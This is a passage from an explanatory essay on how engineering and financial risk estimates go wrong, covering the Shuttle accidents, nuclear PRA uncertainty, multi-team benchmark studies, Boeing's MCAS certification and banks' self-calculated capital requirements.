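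Both accidents involved a known problem. In Challenger's case, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Each joint had a backup seal, but cold weather stiffened both seals. On Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punctured the front edge of the wing. Foam had struck Shuttles many times before. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had estimated that damage to the heat-resistant tiles would destroy a Shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, and identified falling debris as a main cause. Their study did not cover the punctured panel, which was made of a different material.

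Shortly before the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA analysts worked backwards from their latest risk model, removing the improvements engineers had made over 30 years. They concluded that the first flights had each carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 90 at the end. The risk had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had yet recognised its main sources. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents.

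This reconstruction is also a model, and its builders knew which parts had failed. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 missions before Challenger without a loss, so the 1 in 10 estimate may be somewhat pessimistic. But even a risk of 1 in 30 would be more than 3,000 times the managers' estimate.

### Airliners and 10⁻⁹

In aviation, the accident record looks better than the target. Together, the 10⁻⁹ ceilings were meant to allow at most one system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. The world's airliners fly roughly 60 million hours a year, so if every aircraft were exactly at the limit, system failures would destroy about six aircraft a year. In most recent years, large jets have had fewer than ten fatal accidents from all causes, and equipment failure was the main cause of only a minority.

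The comparison is loose for several reasons. The limit assumes a round 100 failure conditions per aircraft, and many conditions have calculated probabilities far below it. Older aircraft met earlier rules. Accidents also rarely have one cause. If a sensor fails and the crew then loses control, an investigator may classify the accident as either a sensor failure or a loss of control, while the calculation covers only the sensor.

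The total also cannot confirm any single estimate. An aircraft type that flies 3 million hours a year would experience a particular failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour about once in 333 years, so decades without it are weak evidence that the estimate is right. An early occurrence is far more informative. Two accidents with the same cause in a type's first two years of service, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, show that somebody misjudged that hazard, even if the fleet's overall record is good.

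### Which errors recur?

At Fukushima and in both Shuttle accidents, analysts had left out a cause or limited their study in a way that excluded it. The problem was not a badly measured failure rate for a part such as a pump or valve. TEPCO's estimates omitted the tsunami, and the tile study did not cover the wing panel.

Backups also failed together, because the same wave reached twelve generators and the same cold reached both seals. Wrongly assuming that parts fail independently distorts an estimate far more than using an inaccurate failure rate for one part.

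The third error is failing to revise an estimate when new evidence of danger arrives, so that it soon understates the risk. Before the accidents, engineers had seen burnt seals and foam strikes and had calculated a 15.7-metre wave, but the official view of the risk did not change.

All these errors made the risk look too low, but accidents are a biased sample of errors, because a model that overstates the danger doesn't lead to an accident that investigators would examine. Such models do exist, as shown by the Dutch river dikes that lasted longer than their calculated failure probabilities suggested.

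## How wrong can the model be?

Analysts usually publish a range around a risk estimate, but the range normally allows only for errors in the input numbers. For example, a PRA might give a core damage frequency with a middle value of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and a 90% range from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. That range would not normally allow for omissions or false assumptions of independence, like those behind the Fukushima and Shuttle accidents, so it doesn't show that the true frequency is very probably within it.

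### What an uncertainty range covers

American reactor owners follow the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, last revised 2017), which distinguishes three types of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model, such as how often a generator fails to start. Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about risks missing from the model, whether analysts left them out knowingly or never thought of them.

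Analysts calculate a range by giving each uncertain input a spread of possible values. A computer picks a value for every input, calculates the accident frequency and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how much parameter uncertainty could change the answer. For model uncertainty, the NRC notes that analysts typically choose one model of the plant and build the PRA on it. They could include several models and weight each by its credibility, as NUREG-1150 did, but they rarely do.

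That choice can matter far more than the inputs. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, and analysts disagree about whether it needs one or both. Each pump fails with probability 0.01, independently of the other. If one pump is enough, cooling fails with probability 0.0001. If the reactor needs both, cooling fails with probability about 0.02, which is 200 times higher. An analyst who assumes that one is enough and varies each pump's failure probability by a factor of three in either direction will publish a range from about 0.00001 to 0.0009, which is far below 0.02.

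The NRC expects owners to rerun the calculation under credible alternative assumptions and check whether the decision would change. Owners can skip this if they use a "consensus model", one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. This spares the NRC from reopening every technical argument in every application, but the specialists who agree on a model can all be wrong about it.

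An owner can address a known omission by extending the PRA or by using pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing risk is small. Neither method works for a cause of failure that nobody has recognised. PRAs also typically leave out the effects of ageing equipment and of how well an organisation runs its plant, because specialists have not agreed on how to model them.

Even parameter uncertainty is easy to mishandle. Suppose two generators fail independently with the same probability, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. The probability that both fail is the average of the two squares, (0.01² + 0.05²)/2, or 0.0013. That is 44% higher than the 0.0009 an analyst would get by squaring the average probability, 0.03. Squaring the average is wrong because the analyst has the same evidence about both generators, so if the probability is 0.05 for one, it is 0.05 for the other too. The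 NRC requires owners to account for this shared uncertainty where it matters.

### Mean, median or 95th percentile?

Whether an estimate meets its goal can depend on which statistic the regulator compares with the goal. For the range at the start of this section, suppose the analyst's beliefs follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The median is then 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the 95th percentile is ten times higher, at 3 × 10⁻⁴.

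On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean of a log-normal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so here the mean is about 2.7 times the median.

| Statistic | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Compared with a goal of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Meets it |
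| Mean | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Meets it |
| 95th percentile | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Misses it |

The goal is 0.86 standard deviations above the median, so there is about a 19% chance that the true frequency exceeds it. An owner who accepts that estimate could still report that the plant meets the goal, and be right by the usual standard.

Many NRC guidelines, including those in Regulatory Guide 1.174, use the mean. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit the number of accidents across a fleet, because the expected number depends on the mean. The median would understate it by a factor of 2.7 in this example. A regulator that wanted to be 95% sure that one plant met the goal would have to compare the plant's 95th percentile with the goal. With the same spread, the plant's median could then be no higher than 10⁻⁵.

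The mean also rises when an analyst reports more uncertainty. If the 95th percentile doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the median stays the same, the mean rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the plant misses the goal. It is sensible to count uncertainty against the plant, but doing so gives the owner a reason to claim that the inputs are better known than they are.

NRC staff consider uncertainty as well as the mean. The NRC noted in 2000 that the 1986 policy asked them to understand the important uncertainties, and they now demand more justification the closer a result comes to the guideline. The 19% is only as reliable as the range. It leaves out unrecognised accidents, which would raise it, but many accepted models are somewhat pessimistic, and correcting for that would lower it.

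### When several teams analyse the same system

Giving several teams the same system to analyse and comparing their answers can show how much the analysts' choices matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran four such exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and whole accident sequences. Poucet (1991) reviewed them in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*. In the exercise on common-cause failure, ten teams studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

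In an early exercise on system reliability, each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. A regulator who received only one team's report would have had too much confidence in it.

That comparison comes from *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), the final report of a later exercise called ASSURANCE. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They visited it together and received the same documents and answers to questions. Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, while the seventh only counted the safety barriers that would have to fail.

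The first estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude, partly for mundane reasons. For one pipe, teams included lengths ranging from 10 metres to 1,000 metres. Some teams ignored valves or the hours when a pipe was out of use, and some took different numbers from the same data source. The organisers then specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate.

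| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues wrote that the spread had fallen to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck unloading arm, but their own figures show that it was still close to three orders of magnitude for the ship unloading arm. In the same figures, the spread for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

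The truck unloading arm shows why agreement between teams is a poor test of accuracy. One team considered four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move, a flange could be defective, or somebody could connect the flanges badly. Published data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three probabilities, which dominated its result. Lauridsen and colleagues called the result exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the remaining estimates differ by a factor of 40. But a truck could plausibly move while connected, and since nobody in the exercise knew the true frequency, the other teams may have been wrong to give such causes little weight.

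The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank ruptured and spilled it on the water ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres. Planning authorities use distances like these to decide where people may build.

The teams did much better at ranking accidents by likelihood. In the first round, the six teams that estimated frequencies agreed on which accident was least likely and nearly agreed on the most likely ones. This supports using risk models to decide which part of a plant to improve first. It gives little support to comparing one team's total with a fixed limit, because another competent team's total for the same plant could fall on the other side of that limit.

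Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway went further by comparing predictions about human error with what real reactor crews did in simulated accidents. An independent group made the comparison, as the NRC describes. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking* stresses that earlier exercises had mostly compared methods with each other. Thirteen teams took part in the Halden study, using thirteen methods between them. According to the NRC, every team received the same information about the crews, the simulator and the procedures. For each action, the teams predicted the probability of error, what would drive it and how the crew would behave.

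The teams' error probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. With one exception, a single team used each method, so the organisers could not easily tell whether a difference came from the method or the analyst. To separate the two, a later American study gave each method to several teams. In a simulator, observers can check a prediction that crews will fail half the time by watching a modest number of them, but it would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

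### The chance that the whole argument is unsound

Comparing teams doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them share. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small estimates, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the estimate. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻⁹, this is its probability if the expert's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is:

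P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an expert argues that a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and that if it is, the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶. This is a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

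The formula is correct, but its result depends on two numbers that the expert did not supply. Ord and colleagues offered some evidence for one of them, the chance of a flaw. They cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also noted that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, despite the obvious stakes. Neither rate comes from risk assessments. Some retractions are for misconduct, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Still, 1 in 1,000 does not look too high for the chance of a flaw in a long technical argument.

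They had no comparable evidence for the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. They assumed a value in the example and acknowledged, in a later discussion of particle colliders, that nobody really knows what it should be. If that probability were one in a million, the overall probability would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Their argument therefore shows that a calculation alone cannot justify belief in a figure of 10⁻⁹, but not that the right figure is 10⁻⁶.

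Their main historical case has the same limitation, because the safety argument was flawed but correcting it revealed no danger. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the probability of its creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and found that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year.

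Ord and colleagues answered several objections. One is that a flaw might equally mean that the risk is lower than the estimate. They accepted that it might, but an estimate of 10⁻⁹ can be too high by at most 10⁻⁹, while it can be too low by almost 1. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They replied that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the argument to their own reasoning. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the risk is 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁶, the average is still about 10⁻⁷.

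A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. Physicists used three to show that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Several theories imply that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that got stuck in the Earth or stars. Even if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Adding arguments helps in the same way as adding generators and has the same weakness, because one mistaken belief about physics could undermine several of them.

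Some experts still quote very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. A figure that small contributes almost nothing to the overall probability unless someone can also show that the chance of an error in the calculation is almost as small.

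Ord and colleagues had to assume how likely an accident is if the risk analysis is wrong. For reactors, the accident record can supply that number. By Raju's count, the world's reactors have averaged about 5 × 10⁻⁴ core melts per reactor-year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plant's PRA is unsound and that, if it is, the plant is only as safe as this average. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ then rises to 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, which still just meets the benchmark. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times higher and makes the original figure almost meaningless.

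### How much confidence can limited evidence support?

Littlewood, Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which makes this kind of doubt explicit. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an engineer must say how likely every possible failure rate is before seeing any test results. Few engineers can defend such a detailed opinion, so in the conservative method they state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then gives the least favourable result that any set of starting beliefs consistent with those statements would produce.

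Suppose a regulator requires a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁴ per hour. From the design and the quality of the work, an engineer is 90% confident that the rate is no more than 10⁻⁵, and says nothing about the other 10%. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly 10⁻⁵ or just above 10⁻⁴, where it is hardest to detect in a test. The starting odds that the system meets the requirement are 9 to 1. After T hours without a failure, they become:

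9 × e^((10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × T) to 1

After 10,000 hours, the engineer can be at least 95.7% confident that the system meets the requirement, and after 30,000 hours at least 99.3%. An engineer with no starting belief who uses the 3/T rule needs 30,000 hours to reach 95%.

The method helps much less in aviation. If the requirement is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and the engineer is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰, a million hours without failure raise the guaranteed confidence from 90% to 90.01%. Nearly all of that confidence still comes from the engineer's judgement of the design.

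A related calculation gives the highest average failure probability consistent with a stated belief. If an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, the remaining 1% could in principle be the chance that it fails every time. The average could then be as high as about 1 in 100. To guarantee an average no higher than 1 in 1,000, the engineer would have to be about 99.91% sure of that same limit. This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the unknown probability set to its maximum, so nobody has to guess it, though the result may be far too pessimistic.

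Conservative Bayesian inference cannot justify the engineer's starting belief of 90%, and it assumes that the test conditions match real use. It is conservative only about what the engineer did not specify, so an overconfident starting belief still produces an overconfident answer. Its advantage is that a regulator can see which belief the conclusion depends on and ask for the evidence behind it.

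### Do layered defences make up for a wrong model?

Practitioners such as George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer and former NRC commissioner, hold that PRA should inform decisions but never be their only basis. The FAA tells aircraft manufacturers to treat their calculations in much the same way. Safety margins and layers of protection guard against whatever the analysts have missed. In a 2007 study of rules for future reactors, the NRC likewise described defence in depth as a way to account for uncertainty.

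A layer of protection can help even if nobody foresaw the accident. Suppose analysts overlooked a cause of core damage that has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If the containment building fails in one in ten of these accidents, large releases from this cause will occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. But one in ten is also an estimate, and it will be wrong if whatever damages the core also damages the containment.

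Downer and others reply that engineers cannot foresee some failures, however thorough their analysis, because their theories and tests are imperfect. Downer calls these failures "epistemic accidents". His best-known example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap that would release the cabin pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up and a large section tore away. A more careful calculation based on the same theory of how cracks spread would have given the same false reassurance.

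It is debatable how many accidents are like this. American investigators blamed the Aloha accident mainly on the airline's failure to find the cracks and loose joints during maintenance. TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave high enough to flood Fukushima. In both cases, people could have acted on evidence available at the time, which suggests that better analysis and inspection would prevent some accidents that later look unforeseeable. Downer's point still holds for the rest, and nobody can say in advance what share of accidents they are.

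The disagreement matters most when a regulator uses the calculation to decide how much other protection is needed. The NRC has moved some way toward doing this. In a policy paper from the late 1990s, it said putting numbers on the layers of protection can help determine "how much defense makes regulatory sense". This can save money on layers that add little. But a layer that guards against an accident missing from the model will also appear to add little, and a regulator who trusts the model could allow its removal.

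## What happened when the assessed party supplied the numbers?

Regulators judge aircraft manufacturers, banks and reactor owners using risk figures that the companies calculate themselves, and a low figure saves the companies money. A manufacturer can do without a second sensor, a bank can lend more with the same capital, and a reactor owner can test equipment less often. In each industry, some of these figures were too low or rested on assumptions that did not hold.

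A figure may be too low because an analyst made an honest mistake or because somebody concealed information that would have raised it. Analysts may also have made favourable choices, picking low values from a range that experts would accept. Suppose an accident requires five failures, and for each one the analyst picks a probability one third below the middle of the plausible range. No single choice looks unreasonable, but the product is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, of what the middle values would give.

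### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is an update of an older airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

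In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, the same type of fault triggered it four times in about six minutes on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. The 2020 *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also describes a flight that the same Lion Air aircraft made with the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely.

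According to the Indonesian accident investigators, Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more demanding conditions, but not as catastrophic. That classification mattered more than any failure rate, because the FAA had long advised manufacturers not to let a single failure cause a catastrophe. With a catastrophic rating, Boeing could hardly have justified a design that relied on one sensor.

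A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later reviewed the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how Boeing met the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in the demanding conditions, so a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would just meet the ceiling. The panel said this was not a standard way to show compliance, and thought the factor of 1 in 1,000 was meant for choosing test flights. In both accidents, the aircraft was climbing after take-off, not flying in the demanding conditions, when false readings triggered MCAS.

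### Four seconds to react

Boeing's ratings depended on its assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to notice the problem and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in that time, and Boeing judged that pilots could easily overcome this.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, where pilots know which failure to expect. Airline pilots on a routine flight do not expect any failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so it could use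 the standard figure without justifying it.

This was probably an honest mistake at first, and the FAA made it too. But Boeing had evidence against the assumption. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and the rules did not require it to.

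American accident investigators also found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unwanted stabiliser movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause one. A false reading from the sensor set off other warnings, such as a shaking control column and an alert that the airspeed displays disagreed. The crews in the accidents had to identify the stabiliser problem amid these warnings.

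### How MCAS grew without a new assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly when approaching a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. The Indonesian investigators reported that the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so the original version would have stopped by itself after a little over two seconds. The later version could keep moving the stabiliser for more than nine seconds, so the pilots' reaction time mattered far more. According to the Seattle Times, the original version also needed a second signal, high acceleration, before it would activate. Boeing removed this condition for low speeds, where the aircraft would not be accelerating sharply, and a single faulty sensor could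 then trigger the system.

Boeing analyzed combined failures for Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so the low-speed version needed no new assessment. It had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance each time.

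Boeing took another shortcut, which hid the danger of a single faulty sensor. Before adding MCAS, it had analysed a worse case, in which the sensor on one side failed completely and the other gave false readings. Because it had already rated that case as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But that case required two failures, and MCAS had made a single failure much more dangerous.

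### What the FAA saw

The FAA lets some manufacturers approve parts of their own designs on its behalf. Boeing employees with this authority are supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing pays them. Most aviation authorities delegate work similarly, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed involved.

The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing work for the FAA.

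The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread its description across several documents sent to different groups. Some did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The panel concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned the system's key details from these documents, including which sensors it used and how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel also thought that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

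Boeing had a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. In notes of a 2013 meeting, a Boeing employee warned that if the company emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabiliser. They checked the plan with a colleague authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed.

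Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence, but accused it of playing down its importance. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

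After the first accident, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem went uncorrected. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues Boeing had to resolve. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. Congress also restricted the FAA from delegating certification of critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

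### Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Banks have far more data on failures than aircraft manufacturers do, because some borrowers default every year. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of the world's main banking regulators, agreed to let large banks calculate how much capital they needed from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default.

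The committee fixed the formula but let banks supply the probabilities. It designed the formula so that, in principle, a bank's losses would exceed its capital no more than once in 1,000 years. This target is also modelled. For a typical $100 business loan, the formula requires about $7.40 of capital if the bank estimates a 1% chance of default per year, and about $5.60 if it estimates 0.5%. (These figures assume that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and that the loan has two and a half years left.) Halving the estimate reduces the required capital by about a quarter.

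Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested these estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks had adopted the new method one group of loans at a time, so a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older fixed rules. The researchers could compare the two groups within a bank, as well as loans from different banks to the same firm. In an earlier version of the study, they found that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For a borrower with an estimated risk of 1%, that would mean a true risk of 1.5% to 2%.

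The financial crisis began soon after the change, so even honest estimates might have looked too low. But loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules, even though they required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake because it suggests that the staff who set prices knew about risks missing from the figures given to regulators.

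Several American banks often share one large loan, and each must estimate the borrower's probability of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared these estimates, so they did not have to wait for defaults. They found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a loan portfolio, the difference was as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third. The pattern was strongest for large, risky loans to borrowers that outsiders could not easily assess. Sincere optimism about a borrower would not explain why banks became more optimistic when they were short of capital.

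### Backtesting and the capital floor

Banks estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators can backtest this estimate by counting how often actual losses exceed it. If the estimate is accurate, this should happen on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days.

Under the rules in force during the financial crisis, a bank with up to four breaches in a year faced no penalty. From the fifth breach, regulators raised the multiplier used to calculate its capital requirement, from 3 up to a maximum of 4 at ten breaches. If breaches happen independently, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year, and a model that produces breaches three times as often as it should has an 87% chance. If a reactor owner understated a core damage frequency by the same factor, claiming 10⁻⁴ per year when the truth was 3 × 10⁻⁴, the reactor would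 have a 99.97% chance of getting through the year without core damage.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, compared large banks' capital in one quarter with their breaches in the next. When a bank's capital fell, it had substantially more breaches in the following quarter, which implies that it had reported too little risk. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. The paper also tested whether banks responded to the penalty schedule. The gain from underreporting changes at the point where penalties begin, and banks' behaviour was consistent with this incentive.

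Backtesting exposed the problem but did not prevent it. A bank that is short of capital today may accept the risk of a penalty next year, when it expects to be in better condition or may no longer exist. Loan defaults are also harder to backtest than trading losses. If 5,000 borrowers each have a 1% risk of default, the bank should expect about 50 defaults. If defaults were independent, 75 would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. But in a recession many borrowers get into trouble together, so the bank can plausibly blame the economy.

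The second remedy is a floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's total capital requirement under its own models should not fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. If the standard method requires $8 billion and the bank's models require $4.4 billion, the bank must hold $5.8 billion, and it gains nothing by reducing its estimate further.

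Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. The European Union's schedule sets it at 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some loans until the end of 2032. The United Kingdom plans to start in January 2027. Canada postponed further increases indefinitely in 2025, leaving its floor at 67.5%. American law already requires large banks to meet the standard minimum even if their own models give a lower figure.

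A floor works even if the regulator never discovers that an estimate is too low. Its drawback is that a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold as much capital as one with riskier loans. The bank may then prefer riskier loans that earn more interest. Regulators used past loan losses to design the standard method, so the floor still depends on outcomes, although not on those of the bank under review.

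### Credit ratings for mortgage securities

Credit rating agencies are private firms that judge how likely a borrower or security is to default. The US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised the largest agencies, and regulators used their ratings to decide what banks and other institutions could hold and how much capital they needed. The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave a low rating could lose the business to a competitor.

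Before 2008, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and divided each security into slices. The lowest slices took the first losses, so the top slice could be safe even if many homeowners defaulted. Banks then combined lower slices from many securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and rating agencies gave much of these CDOs their highest rating, AAA.

The top slice of a CDO is safe only if its components do not fail together, as two generators can if they draw water from the same pump. Suppose a CDO contains ten bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money if at least five default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of a national fall in house prices, which would give each bond a 60% chance of default. Each bond can still have a 5% chance of default overall, but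 the chance that the top slice loses money rises to about 4%, some 650 times higher.

Standard & Poor's had estimated that an AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12% chance of default within five years. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimate. These defaults all came from one housing crash, so they are not independent tests of the model, but the model was supposed to allow for such a crash.

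Adjustments made outside the model were also a problem. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (John Griffin and Dragon Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA share that one leading agency's main model would support with the share the agency approved. The agency frequently approved more, on average by about 12% of the CDO's value. The usual measures of quality did not explain these adjustments well, and the largest went to CDOs for which the model supported a small AAA share. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. That should not have happened if the adjustments reflected real information that the model left out, though some of them may have.

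Lenders also gave false information about the mortgages. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin (2015) compared credit records with what investors had been told, and found false statements about homeowners' equity for 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar ones. Even a perfect model could have produced bad ratings from such data.

Ordinary mortgage securities did much better than CDOs. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) found that AAA-rated mortgage securities issued by private firms before the crisis had lost an average of 2.3% of their value by the end of 2013. The agencies made their worst mistakes on CDOs, which were more complicated, depended more on the assumption about joint failure, and had the shortest history.

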